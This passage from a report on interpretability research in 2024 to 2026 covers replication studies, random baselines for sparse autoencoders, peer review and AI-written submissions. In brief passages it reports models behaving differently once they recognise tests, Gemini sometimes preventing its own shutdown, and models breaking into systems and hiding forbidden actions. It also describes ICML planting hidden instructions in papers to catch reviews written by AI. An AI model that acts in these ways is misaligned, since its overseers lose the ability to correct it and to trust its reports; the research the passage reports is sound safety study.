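Jacopin mainly asked whether small open-weight models plan rhymes as Claude seems to. The study covered four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and ran on one consumer GPU. Steering could raise the probability of a new rhyme word only at the last position before that word, never at the line break.

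A reviewer of an earlier version pointed out that this might not be evidence of planning. The added features directly promote a particular next word, so almost any feature would have its strongest effect at the last position. Jacopin tested this by substituting ten random features in each of three setups. In 25 of the 30 trials, the random feature's effect on the word it most promotes was also strongest at the last position, as the reviewer had predicted.

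In two of the setups, however, the chosen feature had a much larger effect than any random feature. In Gemma 2 2B, no random feature raised its own word's probability above 0.001%, while the chosen feature raised the rhyme word's to 48%. In Llama 3.2 1B the figures were 0.3% and 85%. In the third setup the gap was only fourfold, and Jacopin does not count it as evidence that the chosen feature was special.

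The revised paper also has a larger experiment, with 8,640 lines of verse analysed in total, whereas the earlier version used one prompt and 20 lines per condition. In one Gemma setup, steering at the line break made the added word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases, but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Jacopin then took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied all the activations at the line break from one to the other. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance.

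The earlier version presented the claim that these models improvise their rhymes as a finding. The revised version presents it as an inference from failing to find a plan. That failure also doesn't refute Anthropic's result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is probably hundreds of times larger. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and that the signal got stronger with model size in all three families they studied.

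### Plausible features in random networks

Academics also tested whether the field's standard scores measured what people thought they did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and made copies in which the learned weights were replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of both the original and the random models.

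Heap and colleagues used a common automated procedure to score 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. A language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. It then reads passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The procedure did little better than chance on a control in which each token got fresh random numbers every time it appeared, which shows that it can produce a low score. In the smallest models, however, the trained version scored higher than the random ones.

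A random network can pass this test because it still processes the same word in much the same way each time. A feature that is active only on "serendipitous" is easy to describe, even if the network does nothing useful with the word. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Later layers of the trained models had features active on a wider range of tokens, which the score did not reward. They argue that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find something real in trained models, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing real.

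In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and made the SAE partly random instead. One version fixed the direction of every feature at random, another randomly fixed what activates each feature, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These changes hardly lowered the scores for Gemma 2 2B.

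| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A direction can meet that requirement and still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature that was at right angles to the starting point, so some of these "random" SAEs may have learned a good deal.

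Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which ones an SAE recovered. Three of four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and another design recovered three of the 3,200. How many features an SAE misses depends heavily on its design and on how closely the artificial data resemble a real model's activations.

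Defenders of SAEs have replied that critics test them on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that SAEs may be weak at acting on concepts a researcher already has in mind, but are especially good at finding concepts nobody has thought of. This partly answers the criticism based on random baselines, since a researcher can check each discovery on new data regardless of the SAE's average score. Others dispute the negative results themselves. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a paper that responds to AxBench by claiming in its title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" at steering.

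### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan in the usual way. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many locations separately, and with enough tests, a few will come out positive by chance.

If a researcher tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about seven heads will pass even if none matters. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.035%. Jacopin used a corrected threshold of 0.42% in the rhyme study. In the larger experiment, an effect on Llama's rhyming from the earlier version had a p-value of 4.8%, which meets the usual 5% threshold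 but not the corrected one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, reproduces the error with a language model. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations appeared to correlate with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations but not the misleading probe result. A random network carries information about the words in a review, and words such as "awful" reveal the reviewer's opinion. The probe can therefore predict sentiment better than chance, but this is no evidence that the network has learned about sentiment. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to compare a trained network with randomised copies of it, not only with chance. With 99 copies, a trained network that was no better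 than them would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. When they applied this kind of test to probes, some findings disappeared and others became much smaller.

Other comparisons are narrower. Randomising a single block shows whether that block matters, and using a partly trained checkpoint shows whether the finding depends on the later stages of training.

These tests take little compute for probes but can take a lot for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE, so 99 random copies would take nearly 1,200 hours. A few copies would still catch the worst errors. The results also need careful interpretation. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network still performs a simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input, which an SAE might describe correctly.

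### Many perfect circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's usual tests would pick out a single explanation if a researcher could check every candidate. They found that the tests can fail to do so, and that more data and better statistics would not solve the problem.

They trained a tiny network on exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute this in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and output 1 if either is true. A mechanistic explanation should say which method the network uses and which neurons carry out each step.

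The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. The researchers ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to assign a logical step, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in a circuit so that the steps matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

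The researchers also worked in the other direction, as causal abstraction does, by starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. They tested only two algorithms, and both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different places. A perfect score on this test therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found the right algorithm.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The circuit method yielded a median of 38 explanations for networks with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 for networks with five. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

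One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. If two explanations both predict what a model will do and how to change it, an engineer can use either. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided that researchers say what their explanation is for. The reply is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users, because two explanations could fit every test so far but make different predictions about a new situation.

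Their count also treats the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations. Which neurons run the algorithm matters for editing the network, but less for knowing which algorithm it uses. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit never narrowed the candidates to one.

The main doubt is whether the result applies to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks. A language model does far more than four things, so fewer explanations may fit it. But it is also much larger, and in these experiments larger networks had more explanations. The researchers think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

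### A track for replications

To answer all these criticisms, researchers would need to check earlier results more often, but doing so does little for an academic career. Repeating a study can take as much work as doing a new one, and reviewers score it poorly on originality. BlackboxNLP opened its 2026 special track on reproducibility for such work.

Papers in the track could be up to six pages and went through double-blind review. Authors had to reproduce an established interpretability result and then add something, such as a proper statistical evaluation or a test on untried models and datasets. BlackboxNLP particularly encouraged random baselines and effect sizes. An effect size measures how large a difference is, not just whether it exists, and how researchers express it matters. In one of Jacopin's setups, steering made a word 33,860 times as likely, but its probability was still only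 0.9%.

The workshop's Reproducibility Challenge ran alongside the track, with entries due at the end of July. BlackboxNLP suggested adding new baselines, testing in new settings, and checking whether people find a method useful. Jacopin wrote the rhyme study for a reproducibility track with the same themes. Authors were due to hear back by 8 September, and BlackboxNLP (2026) scheduled the workshop for 28 October in Budapest.

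Main conferences publish some negative results. ICLR accepted the study of random transformers by Heap and colleagues, and ICML accepted *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Both papers challenged a popular method as a whole, and the second also offered baselines that other researchers could reuse. A student who finds that one published circuit doesn't work in a second model has a much narrower result. Such results often have no suitable venue because they are so narrow, according to BlackboxNLP, and a six-page workshop paper is a modest reward for the effort.

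### What review slows and what it misses

Some researchers think review mostly delays exploratory work. Heap and colleagues posted their paper in January 2025, and it appeared at ICLR in 2026. But others can use a preprint's results while its authors wait for a decision. BlackboxNLP's 2026 challenge cited the dead salmon preprint within months of its release. Two of the seven works on the challenge's reference list are LessWrong posts, so some of the criticism that academic venues now want to encourage also comes from unreviewed writing.

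Review also has limited influence over which questions people ask. Anthropic's article on rhyme led to at least four follow-up papers in 2026, in which university researchers tested, measured and extended the company's idea. They couldn't repeat the original experiment because Anthropic has released neither the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku nor the transcoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) raises the same problem with several other measurements that companies have published themselves. Readers can examine the methods but have little chance of repeating the work without the models.

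A reviewer might have improved that article by asking how strongly the model was steered. According to Jacopin, Anthropic gave no number. In the small models, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25 depending on the setup, so the omission could matter a lot to anyone trying to repeat the experiment.

### Whether incentives were the cause

Methods became more automated and better controlled as the field moved into academic venues, but several of these changes began elsewhere. In 2023, OpenAI researchers introduced automated scoring of feature descriptions on the company's own site. That year, Anthropic's self-published paper on SAEs compared a trained one-layer transformer with one with random weights, two years before Heap and colleagues did so with larger models. NLP researchers had used random networks as a control for probes since 2018, and may have brought that habit with them when they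 took up mechanistic interpretability, regardless of what reviewers wanted.

Funders were also asking for baselines by 2025, and better language models made it easy to score thousands of features. Either of these could have produced the same trend without pressure from reviewers.

The best direct evidence comes from papers that changed after a review. Jacopin's random controls and the more cautious claims in the 2023 paper on the indirect object task are examples, but two cases can't show how often this happens. ICLR makes its reviews public, so someone could compare many submitted drafts with the final papers and count how often authors added a control that a reviewer had requested. Tracking the same controls in company articles and forum posts that never went through review would also help. If the controls became common there just as quickly, reviewers were probably not the main cause.

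## How the research questions changed, 2024 to 2026

Peer review had mostly changed researchers' methods, but between 2024 and 2026 their questions changed too. More of them asked what an explanation of a model could be used for, as well as whether it was correct.

University groups now pursue several kinds of question. Some still try to identify the exact algorithm a model uses, as in the study of how Llama tracks characters' beliefs. Others study how mechanisms form during training, how models handle grammar, or how they represent ideas from law and medicine. The choice depends partly on researchers' backgrounds. In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that researchers from the older NLP tradition were more likely to use linguistics and automata theory (the study of simple abstract machines that read symbols one at a time). The newer community was known for its interest in circuits and in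 how abilities appear during training, though NLP researchers had studied training too.

The paper counts described earlier sort work by label or method, so they don't measure how common each question is. But practical use has clearly become a more common goal, and some in the field are unhappy about that. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the July 2026 ICML workshop to encourage debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches", where "ambitious" means trying to reverse-engineer a network more or less completely.

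### Whether the rest of NLP uses the results

Critics have long complained that interpretability research doesn't help anyone build better models. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) checked this complaint against citations and a survey.

"From Insights to Actions" analyzed 185,384 papers. These were all the papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, plus the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. The interpretability track at these conferences grew from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track in the comparison.

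A few famous papers can dominate a citation total, so Mosbach and colleagues measured how often a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. In 2023, the interpretability paper had more citations than a machine translation paper 57.1% of the time, and only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside interpretability, though other tracks were similar.

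Many citations are routine, so the study also looked at what the citing papers did. An academic search engine had marked 456 papers outside the field as strongly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, and over a third of these proposed a new method. The most prominent work in NLP depended on interpretability much less. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper.

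The survey drew 138 responses, 61% of them from people who didn't work on interpretability. Most respondents thought NLP would still have progressed over the previous five years without interpretability findings, but more slowly. They rated the field's value very differently by subject. While 72% called it very important for work on bias, 31% thought it was not important for engineering large language models. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they judge the field by its average paper, while outsiders see only the famous ones.

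These results are encouraging for interpretability broadly, but they are weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that deepens understanding of how NLP systems behave, whether or not it examines model internals. One of their examples of influence is that new methods for reducing bias cite datasets that test models for stereotypes, and those datasets don't involve internals. They also started from two NLP conferences, so they largely missed work published at ICML or on company websites. The survey may have attracted people who already liked the field, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who wasn't a researcher.

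Christopher Potts, the Stanford linguist who helped develop causal abstraction, gives more direct examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013 two researchers used a new method of explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier. The discovery of induction heads later led to improved language model architectures, including H3, the design that had made some forum researchers want to keep interpretability secret. Potts thinks the list of such cases could be very long. These examples refute the claim that interpretability work never helps, though they don't show how often it does.

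When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from interpretability research, a quarter of the responses mentioned a unified, big-picture understanding. The next most common complaints were that the work wasn't useful in practice, didn't improve models and didn't suggest what to do. Some respondents rejected the question's premise, including one who wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

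### What "actionable" required

The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2025), held at ICML on 19 July 2025, addressed the complaint about usefulness. Its call for papers invited applications to problems such as hallucination and bias, and to fields such as healthcare and finance. It also invited comparisons of interpretability methods with fine-tuning and prompting, model designs based on interpretability findings, and tests in realistic conditions. Authors could also argue that usefulness shouldn't be a goal.

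The list of accepted posters gives some idea of what people thought would qualify. It contains 82 different posters, and a title can count in more than one row below.

| Subject named in the title | Posters |
|---|---|
| Steering | 11 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 |
| Probes or probing | 4 |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) | 4 |
| Medical images, patient monitoring or health records | 4 |
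| Circuits | 0 |
| Grammar or syntax | 0 |

Circuits are notably absent, although they had been the field's central object of study. One poster did present MIB, which ranks methods for finding them. But the organisers asked for practical work, so the table shows what researchers consider useful rather than what they mostly study. BlackboxNLP was running a competition on finding circuits that same summer.

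Orgad, Barez and ten colleagues later turned the workshop's discussions into a position paper, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, which ICML accepted in 2026. Eleven of the twelve were at universities. The paper defines research as actionable if it leads people to make decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for some purpose beyond interpretability. It rates actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely a paper specifies the action, and validation is how well it shows that the action works. A paper that only suggests its results "could inform safety research" scores low on both. One that describes a new way to edit a model but never tests it is concrete but not validated.

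By this standard, the indirect object study, the field's standard example of circuit analysis, is at the bottom of both scales. Orgad and colleagues still call such exploratory work "imperative", and they don't want every paper to have an immediate use. Methods at the top of both scales include editing a model's stored facts and extracting chess concepts that improved human players' understanding. In their checklist, Orgad and colleagues ask researchers to name a problem and an audience, carry out the proposed action themselves, and compare it with prompting and fine-tuning.

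In 21.8% of submissions to the workshop, at least one reviewer complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. The rate for the whole field is probably higher, since these researchers had chosen a workshop on actionability.

Better evidence may not be enough to persuade experts in other fields to use interpretability. In a talk at the workshop, *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania argued that these experts had largely stayed away because they didn't know what to do with the explanations. He proposed explanations with mathematical guarantees about what they mean, and tests of whether explanations match how experts think.

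Hullman objects in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that researchers don't need to invent a new standard for actionability. Decision theory measures the value of information by how much having it improves the expected result of the best available decision.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is deceptive. Releasing an honest model is worth 1, releasing a deceptive one is worth −20, and holding the model back is worth 0. With no further evidence, release has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the company should hold the model back. Now suppose a probe flags 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones. If the company releases the model only if the probe doesn't flag it, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.61, so the probe is worth 0.61.

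But questioning the model might catch 80% of deceptive models, with the same rate of false alarms. That would be worth 0.41, so switching to the probe would add only 0.20. This is why comparisons with simpler methods matter so much to people who want interpretability to be useful. The calculation is harder in practice, because nobody knows these probabilities or costs.

### The same turn at company teams

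On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had given up ambitious reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that the team would work directly on problems that have to be solved for advanced AI to go well. It would favour problems suited to interpretability researchers' skills and measure progress with proxy tasks. Researchers can test a proxy task on today's models, and it should track a goal they can't yet test, such as catching a future model that schemes against its developers.

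One stated reason for the change in research questions was that newer models gave researchers more safety problems to study. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Without needing to reverse-engineer the model, Anthropic's researchers found and subtracted a direction in its activations linked to this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%.

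The other main reason was disappointment. The team had spent much of its time in 2024 improving SAEs. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, because the team was improving a score without knowing whether the technique was useful. Complete reverse engineering still seemed far away, though the team didn't rule it out.

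The new approach also affects the choice of models and methods. Nanda, Engels and colleagues want researchers to try prompting, probes and simple steering before anything elaborate. They want a project on GPT-2 small to have an especially convincing link to a real goal. They still let researchers follow their curiosity, but suggest checking after about two weeks whether it has led anywhere. In one of the team's own projects, Gemini sometimes prevented its own shutdown while solving maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and confirmed this by rewording the prompt, without looking at its activations. They acknowledge that their approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability.

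Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Anthropic posted on 3 December 2026, it now gives more attention to work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The update gives several reasons, including these two:

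- Models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its output may reveal less about what it is doing. The team therefore wants monitors that read activations.
- Claude and other models have broken into real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

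Anthropic's team still plans to do basic science on how models think and how training generalises. It plans to study these questions at several levels of abstraction instead of concentrating on the smallest parts.

Other companies are still interested in the original ambition. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire published a 26,000-word post arguing that networks may be easier to understand than people thought. Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI, returned to InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah's 2021 call for proposals used as its example. One neuron in it responds to both cars and cats. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

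Potts called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. But The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had been discussing partnering with Goodfire or buying it, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

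### What could explain the turn

Anthropic's team doesn't need conference papers to keep its funding, so if it also moved towards practical use, academic publishing pressure can't be the only reason the field did.

That pressure may even have slowed the change in universities. Orgad and colleagues complain that a paper can get into a conference on the novelty of its method alone, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". They are campaigning to change the standards, but their complaint fits the way conferences reward originality. By 2025, however, several funders wanted proof that interpretability could beat simpler methods.

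Companies and universities changed their research questions partly for the same reasons. Both had seen SAEs perform worse than simpler baselines, and both had access to more capable models that behaved in more worrying ways. Companies also needed to understand their own products, especially after models caused real incidents.

But the company teams aren't independent of academia. The DeepMind team often publishes at conferences, and it credited academics, including Potts and Jacob Steinhardt, with making many of its points earlier. Bau and Wattenberg gave feedback on its announcement. The influence ran both ways, since DeepMind published its poor results with SAEs four months before the ICML workshop on actionable interpretability. Because there are only two company teams and they have so much contact with universities, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

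### Whether universities should keep the basic questions

One argument for dividing the work between companies and academics is that companies can do the urgent work better. Only Anthropic has the weights and records needed to investigate fully why Claude broke into a system. A doctoral student could instead spend several years on a question such as what a feature is, which no company expects to yield useful results within 18 months. If company teams are dropping such questions, each additional academic who studies them is more valuable.

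Basic research can also be useful in ways its authors didn't plan. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a 2021 study by Geva and others, which described some of a transformer's blocks as a memory that matches patterns to stored information. The study didn't recommend any particular action, but it helped inspire later methods for editing facts in models. One commenter on the DeepMind announcement went further, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will matter, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their work by its expected impact within ten years.

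Researchers may also improve the score and forget the goal. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that they must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. The DeepMind team recognises the problem. A lie detector that works only when a model openly plans to lie could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. But the team denies that proxy tasks have to be narrow. In one practical task that also tests understanding, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it.

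The first argument against leaving basic questions to universities is that if very capable AI arrives within a few years, research that takes ten years will be too late to make it safer. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration, and that some of the field should pursue it. But they think too many researchers already do so because it is enjoyable. One commenter pointed out that most progress in the world comes from modest improvements, and another that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worries people.

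Practical tests can also improve basic research. If a circuit supposedly explains a behaviour, using it to change that behaviour in a realistic setting is a stricter check than repeating the original experiment. Universities can do practical work too, because simple methods such as probes and steering need little computing and researchers can try them on open-weight models.

Universities often aren't good at long projects, because grants last two years, conference deadlines come every year and students need papers to get jobs. This also weakens the argument for a strict division of labour, which depends on universities doing such projects well. Companies still work on some basic questions too, as Goodfire and Anthropic's remaining research on cognition show. A sensible compromise would be for universities to protect some long-term work, particularly on definitions and on what counts as a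 correct explanation, while expecting claims about usefulness to pass practical tests. That long-term work would survive only if grants and hiring rewarded it.

In 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe predicted that even if AI safety researchers lost faith in the field, others would probably continue the work because they were curious and believed that we should understand the tools we use. This prediction has not yet been tested. The company teams have moved away from complete reverse engineering, but they still study model internals for safety reasons. Submissions to the main workshop more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, so researchers have not left the field in large numbers. In their 2026 paper with Orgad, Saphra and Wiegreffe defend exploratory research but argue that usefulness should be one of the field's core objectives.

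## AI-written submissions and the strain on peer review, 2026

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop more than doubled with each new edition, from 143 in 2024 to 801 for the ICML edition in July 2026. The field was becoming more popular and the workshop's rules had loosened, but the 2026 programme chairs also suspected that AI had written many of the papers. The chairs, though experts in the subject, often read an abstract three times without working out what it claimed. Reviewers complained about having to review careless AI-written work.

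Single-author papers rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from about 13 papers to about 190. This increase accounts for more than a quarter of the growth in submissions. Over the same period, the share of papers whose first author was also first author on another submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

The chairs thought AI could help researchers run experiments, find bugs and improve their English, and they didn't object to its use as long as authors knew what was in their papers and could defend it.

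### Measuring AI writing

The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector trained on human and AI writing, to estimate how much of each submission and review was AI-generated. Pangram divides a text into chunks and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. The chairs flagged chunks with a probability above 0.75 and scored each paper by its percentage of flagged chunks. They took this method from NeurIPS (2026), which had used it on submissions to its position paper track.

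This score measures writing style, not who did the research. A paper could score 100% if a chatbot wrote it, even if a student ran every experiment, or zero if a student wrote it unaided after an AI agent did all the research.

Over 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top category, had less than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written, and rejected papers had the highest AI-detection scores. Almost all reviews looked human-written in 2024, but in 2026 half had at least one flagged chunk and 17% were flagged throughout.

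AI-written reviews also gave heavily AI-written papers higher recommendations, averaging 3.82 compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews. For a fairer comparison, the chairs found 24 such papers that had received at least one review of each kind. On these papers, recommendations in the AI-written reviews were 1.38 points higher on average.

The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review. They searched every submission for an abstract that Pangram scored as heavily AI-written and for references to papers that don't exist, read each suspect paper themselves, and rejected only those with incomprehensible abstracts or egregious fabricated references. ICML had given the workshop room for about 200 posters in person, so the chairs created a new tier of virtual posters for other papers that were good enough. Dividing 200 by 801 therefore understates the acceptance rate, and the resulting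 25% isn't comparable with the 65% accepted in 2024.

### Detector errors and other explanations

Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. Jessica Hullman (2026) collected the available audits in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, and in the larger ones this error rate was about 1 in 10,000. Pangram more often fails to detect AI writing. In one audit, it missed 10% of passages written by a model imitating a particular author. Some authors at the workshop may have hidden their use of AI in the same way.

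Human-written text polished by AI is harder to classify. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, took conference reviews from 2017 or earlier and had language models improve only the grammar, flow and clarity. Pangram labelled none of the original reviews as AI-written, but 3.1% of the polished ones. Even if every reviewer at the workshop had used AI only for this kind of polishing, that rate would explain only about 3 of the 17 percentage points. But the error rate rises when a reviewer uploads the paper or forgets to tell the model to preserve the content. A reviewer might also give a model a few genuine opinions to expand, and Pangram's label doesn't show whether the opinions in a review came from the reviewer.

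The results depend heavily on chunk size. When NeurIPS used chunks of 250 to 350 words, 28.2% of its position papers had every chunk flagged. With chunks of about 100 words, only 2.2% did. Shorter chunks make it less likely that a few AI-written sentences will get a whole page flagged, but they also make AI writing harder to detect. Ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT averaged 100% with the longer chunks and 91% with the shorter ones. Scores from two venues are therefore comparable only if both used the same settings.

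The link between AI writing and rejection also has several possible explanations. AI-written papers may contain worse research, reviewers may dislike the style, or experienced researchers may prefer to write their own papers. High scores among the 59 papers rejected before review are partly due to the chairs' use of Pangram to decide which abstracts to look at.

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers. People who let AI write their reviews may be less experienced or more lenient, and 24 papers is a small sample. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) provides better evidence that the prose itself matters. It found that having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise the scores that AI reviewers gave it. It also compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and found that AI reviewers agreed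 with one another too much, both about the same paper and across different papers. Agreement among reviewers who rely on AI is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

These problems extend beyond interpretability. At ICLR 2026, Pangram classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, though Saha and colleagues think this figure probably includes reviews only partly written by AI. In the NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, the share of papers with at least half their chunks flagged rose from 5.6% in 2025 to 43.7% in 2026.

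Interpretability may still be especially exposed to AI-written submissions. An interpretability experiment often needs only a small public model and free software, so an AI agent can cheaply produce something that resembles a paper. ICLR's chairs complained that AI systems have poor taste in research questions, and pointed to a post by the COLM conference's chairs that used the word "slopterpretability".

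### Naming authors and limiting submissions

The workshop's chairs suggested publishing all submissions, including rejected ones, with their authors' names after double-blind review, which might make authors more careful about what they submit. When the chairs asked for permission to publish heavily AI-written abstracts as examples, nearly all the authors refused, which suggests that many would not want their names publicly attached to such work.

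But one researcher, responding to the chairs' analysis, objected that the threat may mean little to people with no reputation to lose. It could also discourage students from submitting unfinished work or negative results, which workshops are supposed to welcome. ICLR already publishes the names of people whose papers it rejects, and this hasn't prevented the problem there. Hullman reports that the conference received more than 60,000 abstracts for 2027, though many would not have become full submissions.

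ICLR also introduced quotas for its 2027 conference. No author may appear on more than 20 papers, and each author may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author who was a reviewer for the conference. ICLR rejected a quarter of these before review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a reviewer among their authors.

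The 20-paper limit will affect very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. Hullman thinks it is much too generous and contrasts it with the rules at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference that set a limit of five papers, dropped anonymity and required authors to explain their papers on video.

The one-paper limit is stricter and could hurt the independent researchers who have long been part of mechanistic interpretability. Someone who has published only on forums or at non-archival workshops may have several good papers but no qualified co-author. ICLR acknowledges that its limits will constrain some good researchers and that its rule gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on.

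*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal whose single-author submissions rose 13-fold in a year, adopted a quota that takes account of co-authors. Each author has an annual budget. In the simplest version of the rule, a paper with *n* authors costs each of them

1 / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*n*).

A single-author paper counts as 1 against its author's budget, while a three-author paper counts as 6/11, or about 0.55, against each author's. With a budget of 2, a researcher could submit two papers alone or three with two co-authors each. TMLR uses a more generous variant that allows two single-author papers a year, or nine papers with nine authors each. Active reviewers and editors get twice the allowance.

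This is fairer to large collaborations than counting the whole paper against every author's quota. Adding an author still reduces the share counted against each of the others, but a gift author now has to use some of their own quota. Any quota limits a careful researcher with three good papers as much as someone who had AI write three bad ones.

### Detectors, watermarks and separate venues

NeurIPS rejected 178 submissions to its position paper track, 18.4% of the total, for breaking a rule that people must substantially write the papers themselves. It requested evidence, such as earlier drafts, for another 123. The rule saves reviewers' time but punishes some authors who used AI heavily and checked every line. The track's chairs accepted this because a reader can't distinguish these authors from careless ones. The workshop's approach was gentler, since a chair read every suspect paper before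 rejecting it, but many AI-written papers still reached reviewers.

ICML 2026 also policed its reviewers. In the papers it sent them, it hid instructions for a language model to add a secret marker to any review it wrote, using white text that people wouldn't notice. ICML rejected about 500 submissions because reviewers linked to them had broken a ban on using AI. A hidden marker is more reliable evidence than writing style, but it catches only reviewers who upload the file and don't remove the marker.

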